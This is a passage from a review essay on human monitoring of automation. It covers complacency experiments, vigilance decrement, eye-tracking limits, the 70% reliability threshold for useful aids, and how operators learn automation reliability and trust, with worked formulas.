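Comparing the experiments also suggests that people accept wrong diagnoses only partly because they leave readings unopened. The table gives the share of readings people opened while the aid was right, and how many people then accepted a wrong diagnosis.

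| Participants | Readings opened | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Half trained with missed alarms | 60% of relevant readings | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Three versions of the aid | 93.5% of necessary steps | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 92.0% of necessary readings | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 97.4% of necessary readings | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Students in the second and third rows checked almost equally thoroughly, but those in the second row had twice the error rate. Part of the gap may be chance. The students in the third row had an extra day of practice and had to pass a test of their diagnostic skills to take part, so they may have been better at recognising what the readings meant.

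To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to know both what a person opened and how they interpreted it. Of these studies, only the 88-student experiment collected both. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the student then reported which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 6 had left necessary readings unopened. Only 1 could correctly report the evidence against the diagnosis and had clearly discounted it. The other 4 had opened everything but could not accurately report what the readings showed.

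So in this experiment, discounting known evidence was the rarer cause, though 11 errors give only a rough estimate of how common each cause is. The interview also relied on memory. The pilots in the 1998 study recalled cues that had never appeared, and a student could have read a flow meter correctly but misremembered the reading a minute later to fit the diagnosis they had just accepted.

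## Why are rare failures missed, even by operators who look?

Most of the experiments so far put several failures into half an hour. Someone supervising real automation may wait years for one, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did. A few researchers have approximated those conditions more closely by giving each person only one or two failures to catch. These studies produce little data, because each participant contributes little more than a single hit or miss, but the failures are surprising, unlike faults that recur every few minutes.

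### One failure to catch

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published an early study, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, in 1996. Participants worked on simulated flight tasks for 30 minutes while an automated routine monitored the gauges, and the routine failed once. Only about half of the people who had other tasks caught the failure. Fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

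Half is a poor result, but it is no worse than the 33% that Parasuraman and colleagues found three years earlier, when the automation failed two or seven times in every ten minutes. So comparing these two experiments doesn't show that rare failures are harder to catch than common ones.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) provide better evidence in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, which compares automation that was 87%, 98% and 99.7% reliable. Participants controlled a simulated flight by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays. As reliability rose, they missed more failures and trusted the automation more. In their own summary, Bailey and Scerbo also report that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system, which is more pessimistic than the account by Onnasch and colleagues.

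The kind of display also mattered a great deal. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind this work, reports that people did worst on the monitoring tasks that took the most thought, and that their performance on these tasks kept falling over time. A person can tell at a glance that a pointer has left its normal range, but when a display requires them to work something out, they can more easily look at it without doing so.

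Bailey also found that the people who trusted the automation most were the worst at monitoring it. Trust may have made them careless, but missing failures could also have made them trusting. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports a US Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the errors and rose among those who overlooked them and so, as far as they knew, had watched the automation work perfectly.

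Only 34% of participants (25 people) identified the miss, while 67% (49 people) identified the false alarm. They therefore overlooked the miss twice as often as the false alarm, close to the ratio of 2.5 that Foroughi and colleagues had found in their earlier experiment with three less reliable displays. This is probably because a false alarm draws attention to the place where the automation is wrong, whereas during a miss the feed looks to a casual observer like any other quiet stretch.

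The 34% is a rough figure because there was only one miss per person. The true rate for people like these could be from about 23% to 45%. All 73 participants worked with the automation, so the experiment can't show how many would have found the same target without it.

The gaze data fit the idea that people missed the errors partly because they looked less. According to *Near-Perfect Automation*, people who detected the errors looked at the centre feed more often and for longer at a time. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern than those who missed it. But the researchers measured that pattern over two minutes centred on the error, so about half of that time came after it. Someone who has just noticed something odd will probably look around more, so the complex scanning may have been a result of catching the error as well as a cause.

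People sometimes accept automated alerts without questioning them. *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* describes an experiment in which participants responded to automated alerts about simulated recordings of a baby's heart rate. In the condition where the system made a single error, no participant rejected the incorrect alert.

### Controllers and airline pilots

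Most of these participants had no professional experience of the work, but trained operators can also miss failures. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). The controllers watched simulated traffic for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, sometimes with an aid that predicted them. They performed better and found the job less demanding when the aid worked. But when it failed to point out one particular conflict, they were more likely to miss that conflict than when they worked without an aid.

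The controllers who missed the conflict had also looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. Because the radar showed the raw data, this is about the most direct link in the research between sampling and a missed failure. But the controllers chose where to look, and those who looked at the radar more may have been better at spotting conflicts for other reasons.

Failing to look was only part of the problem for airline pilots. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator (*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, 2007). The flight included several events designed to make the automation hard to follow. The autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or descending at a set speed, and a small panel shows which ones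 are active. Pilots can select a mode, but the autopilot also changes modes on its own.

The pilots watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode panel. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when the autopilot changed modes. In other cases they looked at the panel but didn't think through what the displayed mode would make the aircraft do. Sarter and colleagues attribute this partly to displays that show too little about the automation and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of its modes.

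Incident reports provide similar but less precise evidence. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a research review, cites an analysis of NASA's database of aviation incidents by Mosier and colleagues. Among the incidents where the analysts suspected overreliance on automation, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance. The analysts knew that something had gone wrong in each case, which makes a lapse easy to see afterwards. "Failure of vigilance" is also a broad label that could describe a pilot who never looked at an instrument, became drowsy, or read the instrument but missed its meaning.

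### Looking too seldom

To catch a failure, a person has to look at the evidence while it is there and then take in what it shows:

*P*(catch) = *P*(look in time) × *P*(take it in, given a look)

An operator who looks in time for 80% of failures but recognizes only half of those will catch 40% of all failures, the same share as an operator who looks in time for only 40% but recognizes every one. An experimenter who counts only missed failures can't tell these two operators apart, although they need different help.

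The first term falls when people look at reliable automation less often, as they do in most of the single-system experiments. To some extent they should look less often, and Moray and Inagaki pointed out that even an operator who samples perfectly will miss some failures.

This explanation fits the air traffic controllers fairly well, but it can't be the whole explanation for the 747 pilots, who sometimes looked at the right panel and still did not understand what was happening.

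### Attention that fades with time

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals towards the end of a watch. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step round a blank clock face and reported its rare double steps. They detected fewer of these after the first half hour. Researchers call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other tasks.

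Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that nobody can keep up unbroken attention, whatever their training or motivation. They cite lifeguards, who become noticeably worse at spotting a drowning swimmer within ten minutes of continuous watching, even if they are experienced. Some of the paper's other evidence is less relevant to missed failures. For instance, attention rises and falls several times a second, which is much too fast to explain why someone misses a gauge fault lasting ten seconds.

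Researchers still dispute what causes the vigilance decrement. One theory is that attention draws on a limited resource that runs down with use, but Sharpe and Tyndall point out that people recover after a short break or a change of task, sooner than this theory would suggest. Another is that monotony makes people respond automatically, but this doesn't explain why attention also fades in complex and engaging tasks. A third theory is that people's control over distracting thoughts weakens. In a fourth, the opportunity cost model, people keep comparing the value of the current task with that of doing something else. If that model is right, the decrement is closely related to the decision to look less often, because people give less attention to a task that seems to offer little after half an hour in which nothing has happened.

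A vigilance decrement could explain the difference in detection between early and late failures in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment. But people who met the failure late had also seen the automation work correctly for longer, so they had more reason to stop checking. An experiment needs to vary both time and reliability to separate their effects.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* measured mind wandering, which may occur when attention fades, at two rates of automation failure. Each of its 16 participants supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot turned the wrong way at 5 of 67 clusters of obstacles (7%) in one session and at 27 (40%) in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about whether they had been thinking about the task, something related to it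 or something else.

Participants' minds wandered more as each session went on. In the first ten minutes, about 30% of their answers reported thoughts unrelated to the task, compared with 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability had no detectable effect on this, even though participants trusted the more reliable one more and found it less demanding to supervise. This suggests that time is enough to make the mind wander, even without high reliability.

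The sample was small, and both versions of the autopilot failed often by the standards of real aircraft. Participants also had much the same work to do in each session, because they had to click a button twice for every obstacle to confirm the autopilot's decisions. Having something to do may matter more than reliability. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no need to interact with the system. The pilots tended to use the free time to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

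The drone experiment provides little evidence about whether mind wandering causes people to miss failures. An orange circle appeared when the drone came too close to an obstacle, and participants had no other task, so they caught most of the autopilot's errors, 92% with the better autopilot and 87% with the worse one. (These two results must be swapped in the paper, because people can't have detected 23 errors in a session that contained only 5.) None of the answers that came just after an action coincided with a missed collision, so answers given around missed collisions couldn't be compared with the others.

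Lapses of attention explain some missed failures better than others. One lapse is enough to miss a target that crosses a screen in a few seconds. But the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver displayed "DR" for more than 33 hours, through several changes of watch. Nobody's attention lapses for that long, so the officers must have missed the letters at times when they were reasonably alert.

### Looking without taking it in

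In 1997, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues placed the gauges of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery on top of the tracking display, so that anyone looking at the target also had the gauges in view. People still detected fewer faults when automation monitored the gauges than when they did so themselves.

The overlap removes large eye movements but not small ones. Participants could have kept their eyes on the target and never looked directly at a pointer a few degrees away, and this can't be ruled out without precise gaze data. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people miss failures only because the evidence is in another place. The gauges were in the same place in both conditions, so participants must have given them less attention when they thought the automation was handling them.

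In the AutoCAMS experiments, a participant has to click on a reading to see it, which avoids the problem of small eye movements. In the 88-student experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 5 of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so looking too rarely or at the wrong time cannot explain those five mistakes.

Perhaps some operators opened the readings just to complete the procedure and did not compare each one with the value the diagnosis implied. The click log can't show whether they made that comparison.

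Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. Kennedy (2021) studied it using an unexpected runway incursion, in which something enters a runway that should be clear. People were most likely to notice the incursion when the flight was partly automated and their workload was moderate. With full automation and a low workload, they did about as well as when flying by hand, so more automation doesn't always mean that people notice less.

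Kennedy also found that people with larger pupils were more likely to notice the incursion. In the drone experiment, participants' pupils were slightly smaller when their minds had wandered (3.75 millimetres on average, compared with 3.93 when they were focused), and they blinked more. But *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports no difference in how often their eyes moved or how long each fixation lasted. An eye tracker that only counts looks would have recorded much the same thing whether or not a participant was focused on the task.

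The use of eye trackers to train and assess pilots is growing, but Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, warn against relying on gaze alone. They cite the 747 study, which Mumaw had worked on, as evidence that pilots can look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it. A pilot may also know something without having looked at it directly. Mumaw and Billman recommend adding other measures, such as what pilots report and what they do with the controls.

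### When it makes sense to doubt what one sees

A person may also see the contradictory evidence, understand it and decide that the machine is more likely to be right. With very reliable automation this can be reasonable. Suppose, as an illustration, that an operator misreads a gauge 2% of the time, and that a misreading always reverses what the gauge shows. The operator takes a reading that seems to contradict the automation. If the automation is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the probability that it is wrong in this one is

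0.98*e* / (0.98*e* + 0.02(1 − *e*))

For automation that is 87% reliable, *e* is 0.13 and the probability that the reading is correct is 88%, so the operator should believe the gauge. For automation that is 99.7% reliable, *e* is 0.003 and the probability is only 13%, so the operator has probably made a mistake, even though the reading and the operator's skill are the same in both cases.

A 13% chance that the automation is wrong is a good reason to look again. If a second reading also contradicts the automation, the chance rises to 88%, assuming that misreading the first does not make the operator more likely to misread the second. An operator who dismisses the first reading without looking again will usually be right, so experience will seem to support the habit until the automation fails. The Royal Majesty's officers may have done something similar when lookouts reported lights and discoloured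 water that did not fit the position on the chart.

### What a rule about frequency leaves out

The square-root rule assumes that a look always reveals a failure. It is easy to relax this assumption. Let *q* be the chance that a look at a failed system makes the operator aware of the failure, and suppose for now that each look is independent of the ones before. The first look comes *T*/2 minutes after the failure on average. Each unsuccessful look adds another *T* minutes, and on average there are (1 − *q*)/*q* of them, so

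Average delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q* = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

Putting this delay into the earlier formula gives

Cost per minute = *k*/*T* + *λcT*(1/*q* − 1/2)

Best interval = √(*k* / (*λc*(1/*q* − 1/2)))

With the same figures as before (*k* = 1, *c* = 2 and *λ* = 0.01), an operator who takes in everything should look every 10 minutes, at a total cost of 0.20 per minute. If the operator takes in only half of what they look at, the cost of looking every 10 minutes doubles to 0.40. The best interval is then 5.8 minutes, which lowers the cost only to about 0.35. Looking nearly twice as often therefore removes about a quarter of the added cost. Looking every 10 minutes with full attention would remove all of it, if this took no more effort.

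Under the rule for verification, people who take in less should sometimes check a single output, such as a diagnosis, less often, because *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error, depends on the person as well as the evidence. If the person in the earlier example overlooks half of the errors that the check would otherwise reveal, *d* falls from 80% to 40%, and checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 5%, instead of 2.5%. The rule is right about whether such a poor check is worth the time, but following it doesn't make the person less likely to misread what they do check.

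Assuming that looks are independent also overestimates how often operators notice failures. The assumption is reasonable for brief lapses, because someone whose mind wandered during one look may be alert for the next. But it fails when operators don't understand what they see. A 747 pilot who doesn't know what a mode does won't learn it by rereading the mode's name. Suppose that every operator has an independent 50% chance of noticing a failure at each look. After five looks, 97% of them will have noticed it. Now suppose instead that half of the operators understand the display and notice the failure at once, while the other half never will. In both cases 50% notice at the first look, but in the second case the figure is still 50% after five looks, or after fifty.

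The officers of the Royal Majesty did know what "DR" meant, but their checks don't seem to have been independent either. They took about 33 hourly positions from the receiver after it lost its satellite signal. If each reading had given them even an independent 10% chance of noticing the letters, they would have had about a 97% chance of noticing them at least once. By their own testimony, they never did. Each time, the officers went to the screen for the latitude and longitude, and found them. Plotting the position every half hour would have meant reading the same two numbers about 66 times.

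## Below what reliability is automated help worse than none?

As automation becomes more reliable, people tend to miss a larger share of its failures, but they also have fewer failures to catch. Suppose that an alarm never sounds falsely, that it detects a share *r* of all faults, and that the operator deals with every fault it announces. If the operator also finds a share *h* of the faults that the alarm misses, then

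Joint detection = *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*

If an alarm detects 70% of faults and the operator catches 80% of the rest, together they detect 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80, or 94%. Suppose a better alarm detects 95%, but the operator pays so little attention that they catch only 33% of the rest. Together they now detect 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.33, or about 97%. A researcher who looked only at the operator would see a large decline, even though about 34 of every 1,000 faults now go unnoticed instead of 60.

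The formula fits the results for the four alarms that Onnasch and colleagues tested in Berlin. It overestimates joint detection by at most 1.5 points, presumably because students sometimes failed to deal with a fault that the alarm had signaled.

Now let *m* be the share of faults that the operator detects when working alone. The alarm improves detection only if *r* + (1 − *r*)*h* is greater than *m*, which means that

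*h* > (*m* − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

With *m* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.70, *h* must be above 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. Working alone, this operator finds 90 of every 100 faults. The alarm misses 30, so the operator must find more than 20 of those to do better with the alarm than without it. They can therefore become much less watchful before the alarm does any harm. If the alarm detects more faults than the operator would alone, it helps however little the operator looks.

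Solving for *r* instead gives the detection rate that an alarm must exceed to be any help, (*m* − *h*)/(1 − *h*):

| Operator's detection when working alone | Operator catches 80% of the alarm's misses | Operator catches 60% | Operator catches 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Any alarm helps | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 98% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

Even for an alarm that never sounds falsely, the minimum useful reliability can be almost anything, depending on how well the operator performs without help and how much their attention drops with it. Researchers still often quote a single figure of 70%.

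### Where the 70% comes from

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed the figure in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), a synthesis of earlier experiments. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe their method in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Wickens and Dixon used only experiments that met four conditions. Participants could see all the raw data that the aid used. The experiment compared unaided work with work using an aid that made errors. The published account gave enough detail to calculate the share of cases the aid got right. Finally, participants had experienced the aid's errors in training or at least knew that it was imperfect.

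Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2. For example, an aid scored −2 if people did significantly worse with it than with another aid that was already significantly worse than none. A straight line fitted to the scores rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70% reliability. According to Schuler, reliability explained 41% of the variation in the scores.

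Later accounts disagree about the details. Rein and colleagues count 16 studies and give a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Schuler counts 20 studies, while Onnasch and colleagues count 22 and give an interval of 65% to 75%. Rein and colleagues' account is probably the safest because they went back to the individual studies, but the choice makes little practical difference. Both intervals describe the uncertainty about where the average line crosses zero, not the range of thresholds for particular aids and tasks. They are probably too narrow even for that, because several comparisons often came from the same experiment.

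Scoring by significance also ignores the size of the effect, so a large benefit can score 0 in a small experiment and a trivial one can score 1 in a big experiment. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, dividing the difference between aided and unaided performance by its standard deviation. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three, for a total of 34 comparisons. They left out the well-known 1993 experiment on complacency by Parasuraman and colleagues because it had no sufficiently comparable unaided condition. Without one, the experiment can't show whether the automation did more harm than good.

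The new line was

Effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The fitted line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but this is weak support for it. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation, and when Rein and colleagues resampled their 34 comparisons a million times, the 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%.

There is little evidence on poor aids. Only 11 of the comparisons, from four studies, involved aids less than 70% reliable. In two studies from Dixon and Wickens's group at the University of Illinois, people mostly did worse with the aid. In a visual search experiment by Galster and colleagues (2001), a 67% reliable aid improved performance by about three standard deviations, a very large effect. In the fourth study, certified air traffic controllers did about equally well with and without a 67% reliable aid.

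All nine negative effects in the analysis came from the two Illinois studies, which used very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that the other ten studies alone would not give a crossing point. The 70% threshold may therefore reflect one laboratory's tasks as much as automation in general.

### The same reliability can help or hurt

In another experiment by the Illinois group, Wickens and colleagues found that workload determined whether 60% reliable alarms helped or harmed drone pilots' performance. In quiet periods, all the pilots detected every failure, but those with a 60% reliable alarm took just over 3 seconds, compared with about 7 seconds for those with no alarm. In busy periods, pilots with either type of 60% reliable alarm detected far fewer failures than those with none, and the group whose alarm was prone to false alarms detected only 42%.

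The alarm's own misses can't easily explain the 42%, because it missed only one failure in ten. These pilots took 23 seconds on average to respond, and each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so they probably ran out of time on some real alarms. The joint detection formula assumes that the operator deals with every fault the alarm signals. When operators doubt the alarm or are too busy to answer it, the two together can detect fewer faults than the alarm alone.

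The type of error matters too. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, one aid was prone to false alarms and the other to misses, but both were 60% reliable. The researchers measured how well students told failures from non-failures on a scale called *d*′, where 0 is chance. Students without an aid scored 3.03. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid scored significantly lower, at 2.04, partly because they accepted 35% of its false alarms. Those with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, which was not significantly different from working alone.

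The miss-prone aid detected only 20% of failures, but students caught 95% of those it missed. They also caught every failure it announced, so joint detection was 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.96. However, these students also reported a failure in 18% of the trials where nothing had failed and the aid was silent. A formula for detection alone can't account for these false reports or for effects on other work, such as the decline in tracking among the students in Berlin who had the worst alarm. That alarm still raised joint detection, even though it was below the 70% threshold.

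An aid's reliability depends on which cases a researcher counts. If faults are rare and correct silences are counted, an alarm that never sounds can be at least 70% reliable. The FAA's conflict probe is software that warns, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft may come too close. The FAA wanted to know whether the probe was accurate enough to show on controllers' radar displays. Rein and colleagues found that its reliability was above their 39% to 72% interval when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the probe had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they counted none of these pairs.

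Other measures did not give a better threshold. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between an aid's benefit and either its hit rate or its positive predictive value. The benefit seemed to fall as the false alarm rate rose, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results.

The comparison also depends on whether people have access to the raw data. Wickens and Dixon chose experiments in which people could do the whole task without the aid. But someone in another building can't notice a fire in a storeroom, so *m* is zero. A remote smoke detector that catches half of all fires is then better than none, provided that its false alarms don't cause too much trouble.

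The threshold also depends on how people use the aid. In principle, an operator could ignore a bad aid and do about as well as before, apart from the interruptions. Wickens and Colcombe, who put the threshold at around 75%, note that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. People can also underuse a good aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid whose *d*′ was 3. Their performance was close to the predictions of the least efficient models of combining two opinions, and they used the aid's advice much less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. Training people to use an aid better could therefore lower the reliability at which it becomes worth having.

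### A second threshold near 70%

Schuler's meta-analysis contains a similar figure, but it marks the point above which people accept an automated system's output more often than they check it. Schuler calls this the "choice threshold". It falls at a predictive value of about 70% for alarms (the share that were real) and about 60% for silences (the share that were correct). For every ten-point rise in predictive value, the share of outputs people accepted without checking rose by about 7 points for alarms and about 9 points for silences, and checking fell in both cases.

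Schuler suggests that people check appropriately, since they switch between checking and accepting at about the point where Wickens and Dixon found that aids become worthwhile. The match is probably a coincidence, because Wickens and Dixon measured reliability across all cases, while Schuler used the predictive values of alarms and silence, which can be very different for the same device. The switch also shows only where people accept and check equally often. Whether they should check depends on how long a check takes and how much harm an error does.

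It is also uncertain where the lines cross. The line for checking alarms comes from three papers, compared with 12 for the line for following them without checking. If those three happened to use quick checks, people would have checked more and the lines would have crossed at a higher value.

### Output that is not a yes or a no

The experiments behind the 70% figure mostly involved aids that reported whether something was present. If it is present in half of cases, such an aid can be right half the time by guessing. An aid that names one of ten equally likely faults would be right only 10% of the time by guessing, so 60% accuracy is much further above chance for that aid.

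For output that saves the operator work, the threshold also depends on how long it takes to check the output compared with doing the work. Suppose that doing a task by hand takes time *W*, that a check takes time *k* and always reveals an error, and that the operator does the task by hand whenever the output is wrong. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, the average time with it is *k* + (1 − *r*)*W*. This is less than *W* when

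*r* > *k*/*W*

If finding a clause in a pile of contracts takes an hour and checking a suggested page takes a minute, a search aid saves time if it is right more than 1 time in 60, or about 2% of the time. But if the only way to check a total is to add up the figures again, an aid that does the adding saves no time for someone who checks every total, even if it is always right.

The 2% figure assumes that the check finds every error. Suppose it finds only 80% of wrong pages, each one it misses wastes 1,000 minutes later, and the operator makes no mistakes when searching by hand. A wrong suggestion then wastes an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 248 minutes, plus the minute spent checking. The aid saves time only if more than 76% of its suggestions are right.

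## How do operators learn how reliable the automation is?

Operators need to know how often the automation is wrong before they can decide how much to check it, and often they can find out only by checking.

Suppose an operator checks 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the operator can rule out error rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. After *n* checks with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. An operator who checks one output in ten needs 1,000 outputs to complete 100 checks. If the error rate is 3%, the 900 unchecked outputs contain about 27 errors.

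In the earlier example, a two-minute check that finds 80% of errors was worth doing if more than 2.5% of outputs were wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%, the operator needs to do about 150 checks without finding an error, which takes five hours. Showing with the same confidence that automation fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 checks without an error, even if the checks catch every error.

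Under the verification rule, the only benefit of a check is the loss it prevents in the current case. But a check also helps the operator decide how much to check later, so early checks on a new system are worth more than the rule implies. This added value depends on how long the operator will use the system and whether its reliability will stay the same.

Operators don't always discover that they have misjudged how reliable an automated system is. An operator who underestimates an automated adviser will keep checking it and find that it is usually right, but one who overestimates it may stop checking and never find out. Lee and See point out in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, that unjustified distrust can also last when the automation runs a process, because an operator who takes over from an automatic controller can no longer see how well it would have done.

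### When people see every answer

People are slow to learn how reliable a system is, even when they find out after each recommendation whether it was right. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed data from 260 undergraduates in three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Participants classified ships on a map, saw an automated recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the probability that the next recommendation would be right.

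The automation's reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In others, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. Participants' estimates of the reliability moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true figure and did not fully reach it. The most recent recommendations also strongly affected the estimates.

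One of the models that Strickland and colleagues consider, the delta rule, has this kind of recency effect. After each case, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

New estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. With *α* = 0.1, a single failure lowers an estimate of 98% to about 88%, and it takes 17 correct cases to get back to 98%. The estimate can therefore fall sharply and recover slowly even if the person has no special sensitivity to failure, because each success is only slightly better than they expected, while a failure is much worse.

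The same rule gives poor estimates when failures are rare. If the automation is wrong 1% of the time, the person's estimate of the error rate jumps to about 10% just after a failure and drops below 1% after about 22 correct cases. Since most runs of correct cases are longer than that, the person underestimates the error rate more than three-quarters of the time. A lower learning rate would make the estimate steadier, but the person would take longer to notice a real change in the error rate.

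Operators could instead give every past case the same weight, which makes the best use of the evidence if reliability is constant. But when Wang and colleagues fitted such a model to people's judgements, some participants changed their minds faster than it predicted. Giving more weight to recent cases is reasonable if the automation might have changed, as it had in most of the conditions Hutchinson and colleagues tested.

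### Trust after a fault

Much of the research on how people learn about automation measures their trust in it, not their estimates of its reliability. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People base that attitude partly on how reliable they believe the agent is.

In 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray published influential experiments on how trust changes. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control automatically or by hand. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually if the fault went away. If the fault continued, trust kept falling until operators understood it and learned to work around it. A fault affected trust most immediately after it occurred, but some of the effect carried over into later trials and faded exponentially,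 much as it would under the delta rule.

Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), found that operators decided whether to use automatic control based on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the controller. Someone who distrusts a controller may still use it if they expect to do worse by hand. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. Because the biases contributed to this close fit, it doesn't show how much trust matters by itself.

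Trust did not always recover fully when a controller became reliable again. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who had switched to manual control could not see the improvement. They also cite a study in which people who started with an unreliable system still trusted and used it less after it improved.

Operators in the pasteurisation plant lost trust in the controller that had failed, but not in similar controllers that worked independently. This seems to conflict with the conclusion of Foroughi and colleagues, who inferred that trust was system-wide because participants looked equally at three displays. However, participants could also have looked equally because they followed a fixed checking routine.

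### The first failure

Some researchers think that people handle an automated system's first failure worse than later ones, because they become more watchful once they know it can fail. The evidence for this first-failure effect is mixed. Wickens and colleagues found no such effect in 2000, but Rovira and colleagues reported one in 2007. The AutoCAMS experiment on missed alarms fits the idea, since most students who had only heard a warning overlooked the first miss but few overlooked the second.

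Someone who learns sensibly from evidence should show some effect of this kind. A standard estimate of an error rate, for a person who starts with no idea what it is, is

Estimated error rate = (errors found + 1) / (cases checked + 2)

After 100 clean checks, the estimated error rate is 1/102, or about 1.0%. If the next check finds an error, the estimate nearly doubles to 2/103, or 1.9%. A second error straight afterwards raises it by only about half, to 2.9%. Under the square-root rule, the operator should look about 41% more often after the first error and another 22% more often after the second. An operator who had believed the system could not fail should change even more.

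This may help explain the conflicting results. A first failure should have a large effect on people who expected perfection and a small one on people who already knew roughly how often the system fails. The effect is also hard to measure in experiments, because each participant experiences only one first failure and has had more practice by the time of the next.

### Does trust predict checking?

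According to Lee and See, trust guides people's use of automation but doesn't determine it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence matter too. They also say that people may monitor a system less once they trust it highly, so they can miss its occasional faults and come to trust it even more.

Some of the evidence for a link between trust and monitoring came from a 1996 pasteurisation experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to repeat their study as a failure. But the last of Lee's four experiments also supports the link, because operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

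Eye tracking gives a similar result. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and distinguished three kinds of trust: in the automation's performance, in how it worked, and in the purpose behind it. People who had more trust in its performance looked less often at the automated monitoring task. The other two kinds of trust had no such relation to looking. This makes sense if people look more often when they expect to find more errors, since that expectation depends most directly on how well they think the automation performs.

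None of this shows that trust causes people to check less. More reliable automation can both raise trust and reduce checking, and overlooking errors can also raise trust, as it did in the experiment by Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter would have to change what people believe about a system without changing the system.

Lee and See describe a 1995 study of warnings by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. False alarms usually slow people's responses, but in this study, rumours that the alarm was more accurate than it really was counteracted this effect. The experiment concerns compliance rather than checking, but it shows that hearsay can change how people respond to a device even when they have their own experience of it.

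### Questionnaires about complacency

Other researchers have looked for a stable personal tendency to check too little, which they call complacency potential. Most items on the standard questionnaire, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993, are about how much people trust particular technologies. One item is about whether they feel safer using a cash machine than a human bank teller.

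Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, wrote ten questionnaire items and tested them on 475 people online. The items formed two scales, one for willingness to hand over work to automation and one for attitudes to monitoring it, such as whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. Participants also said how often they would monitor automation in imaginary situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they were very busy.

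| Questionnaire | Correlation with how often people said they would monitor |
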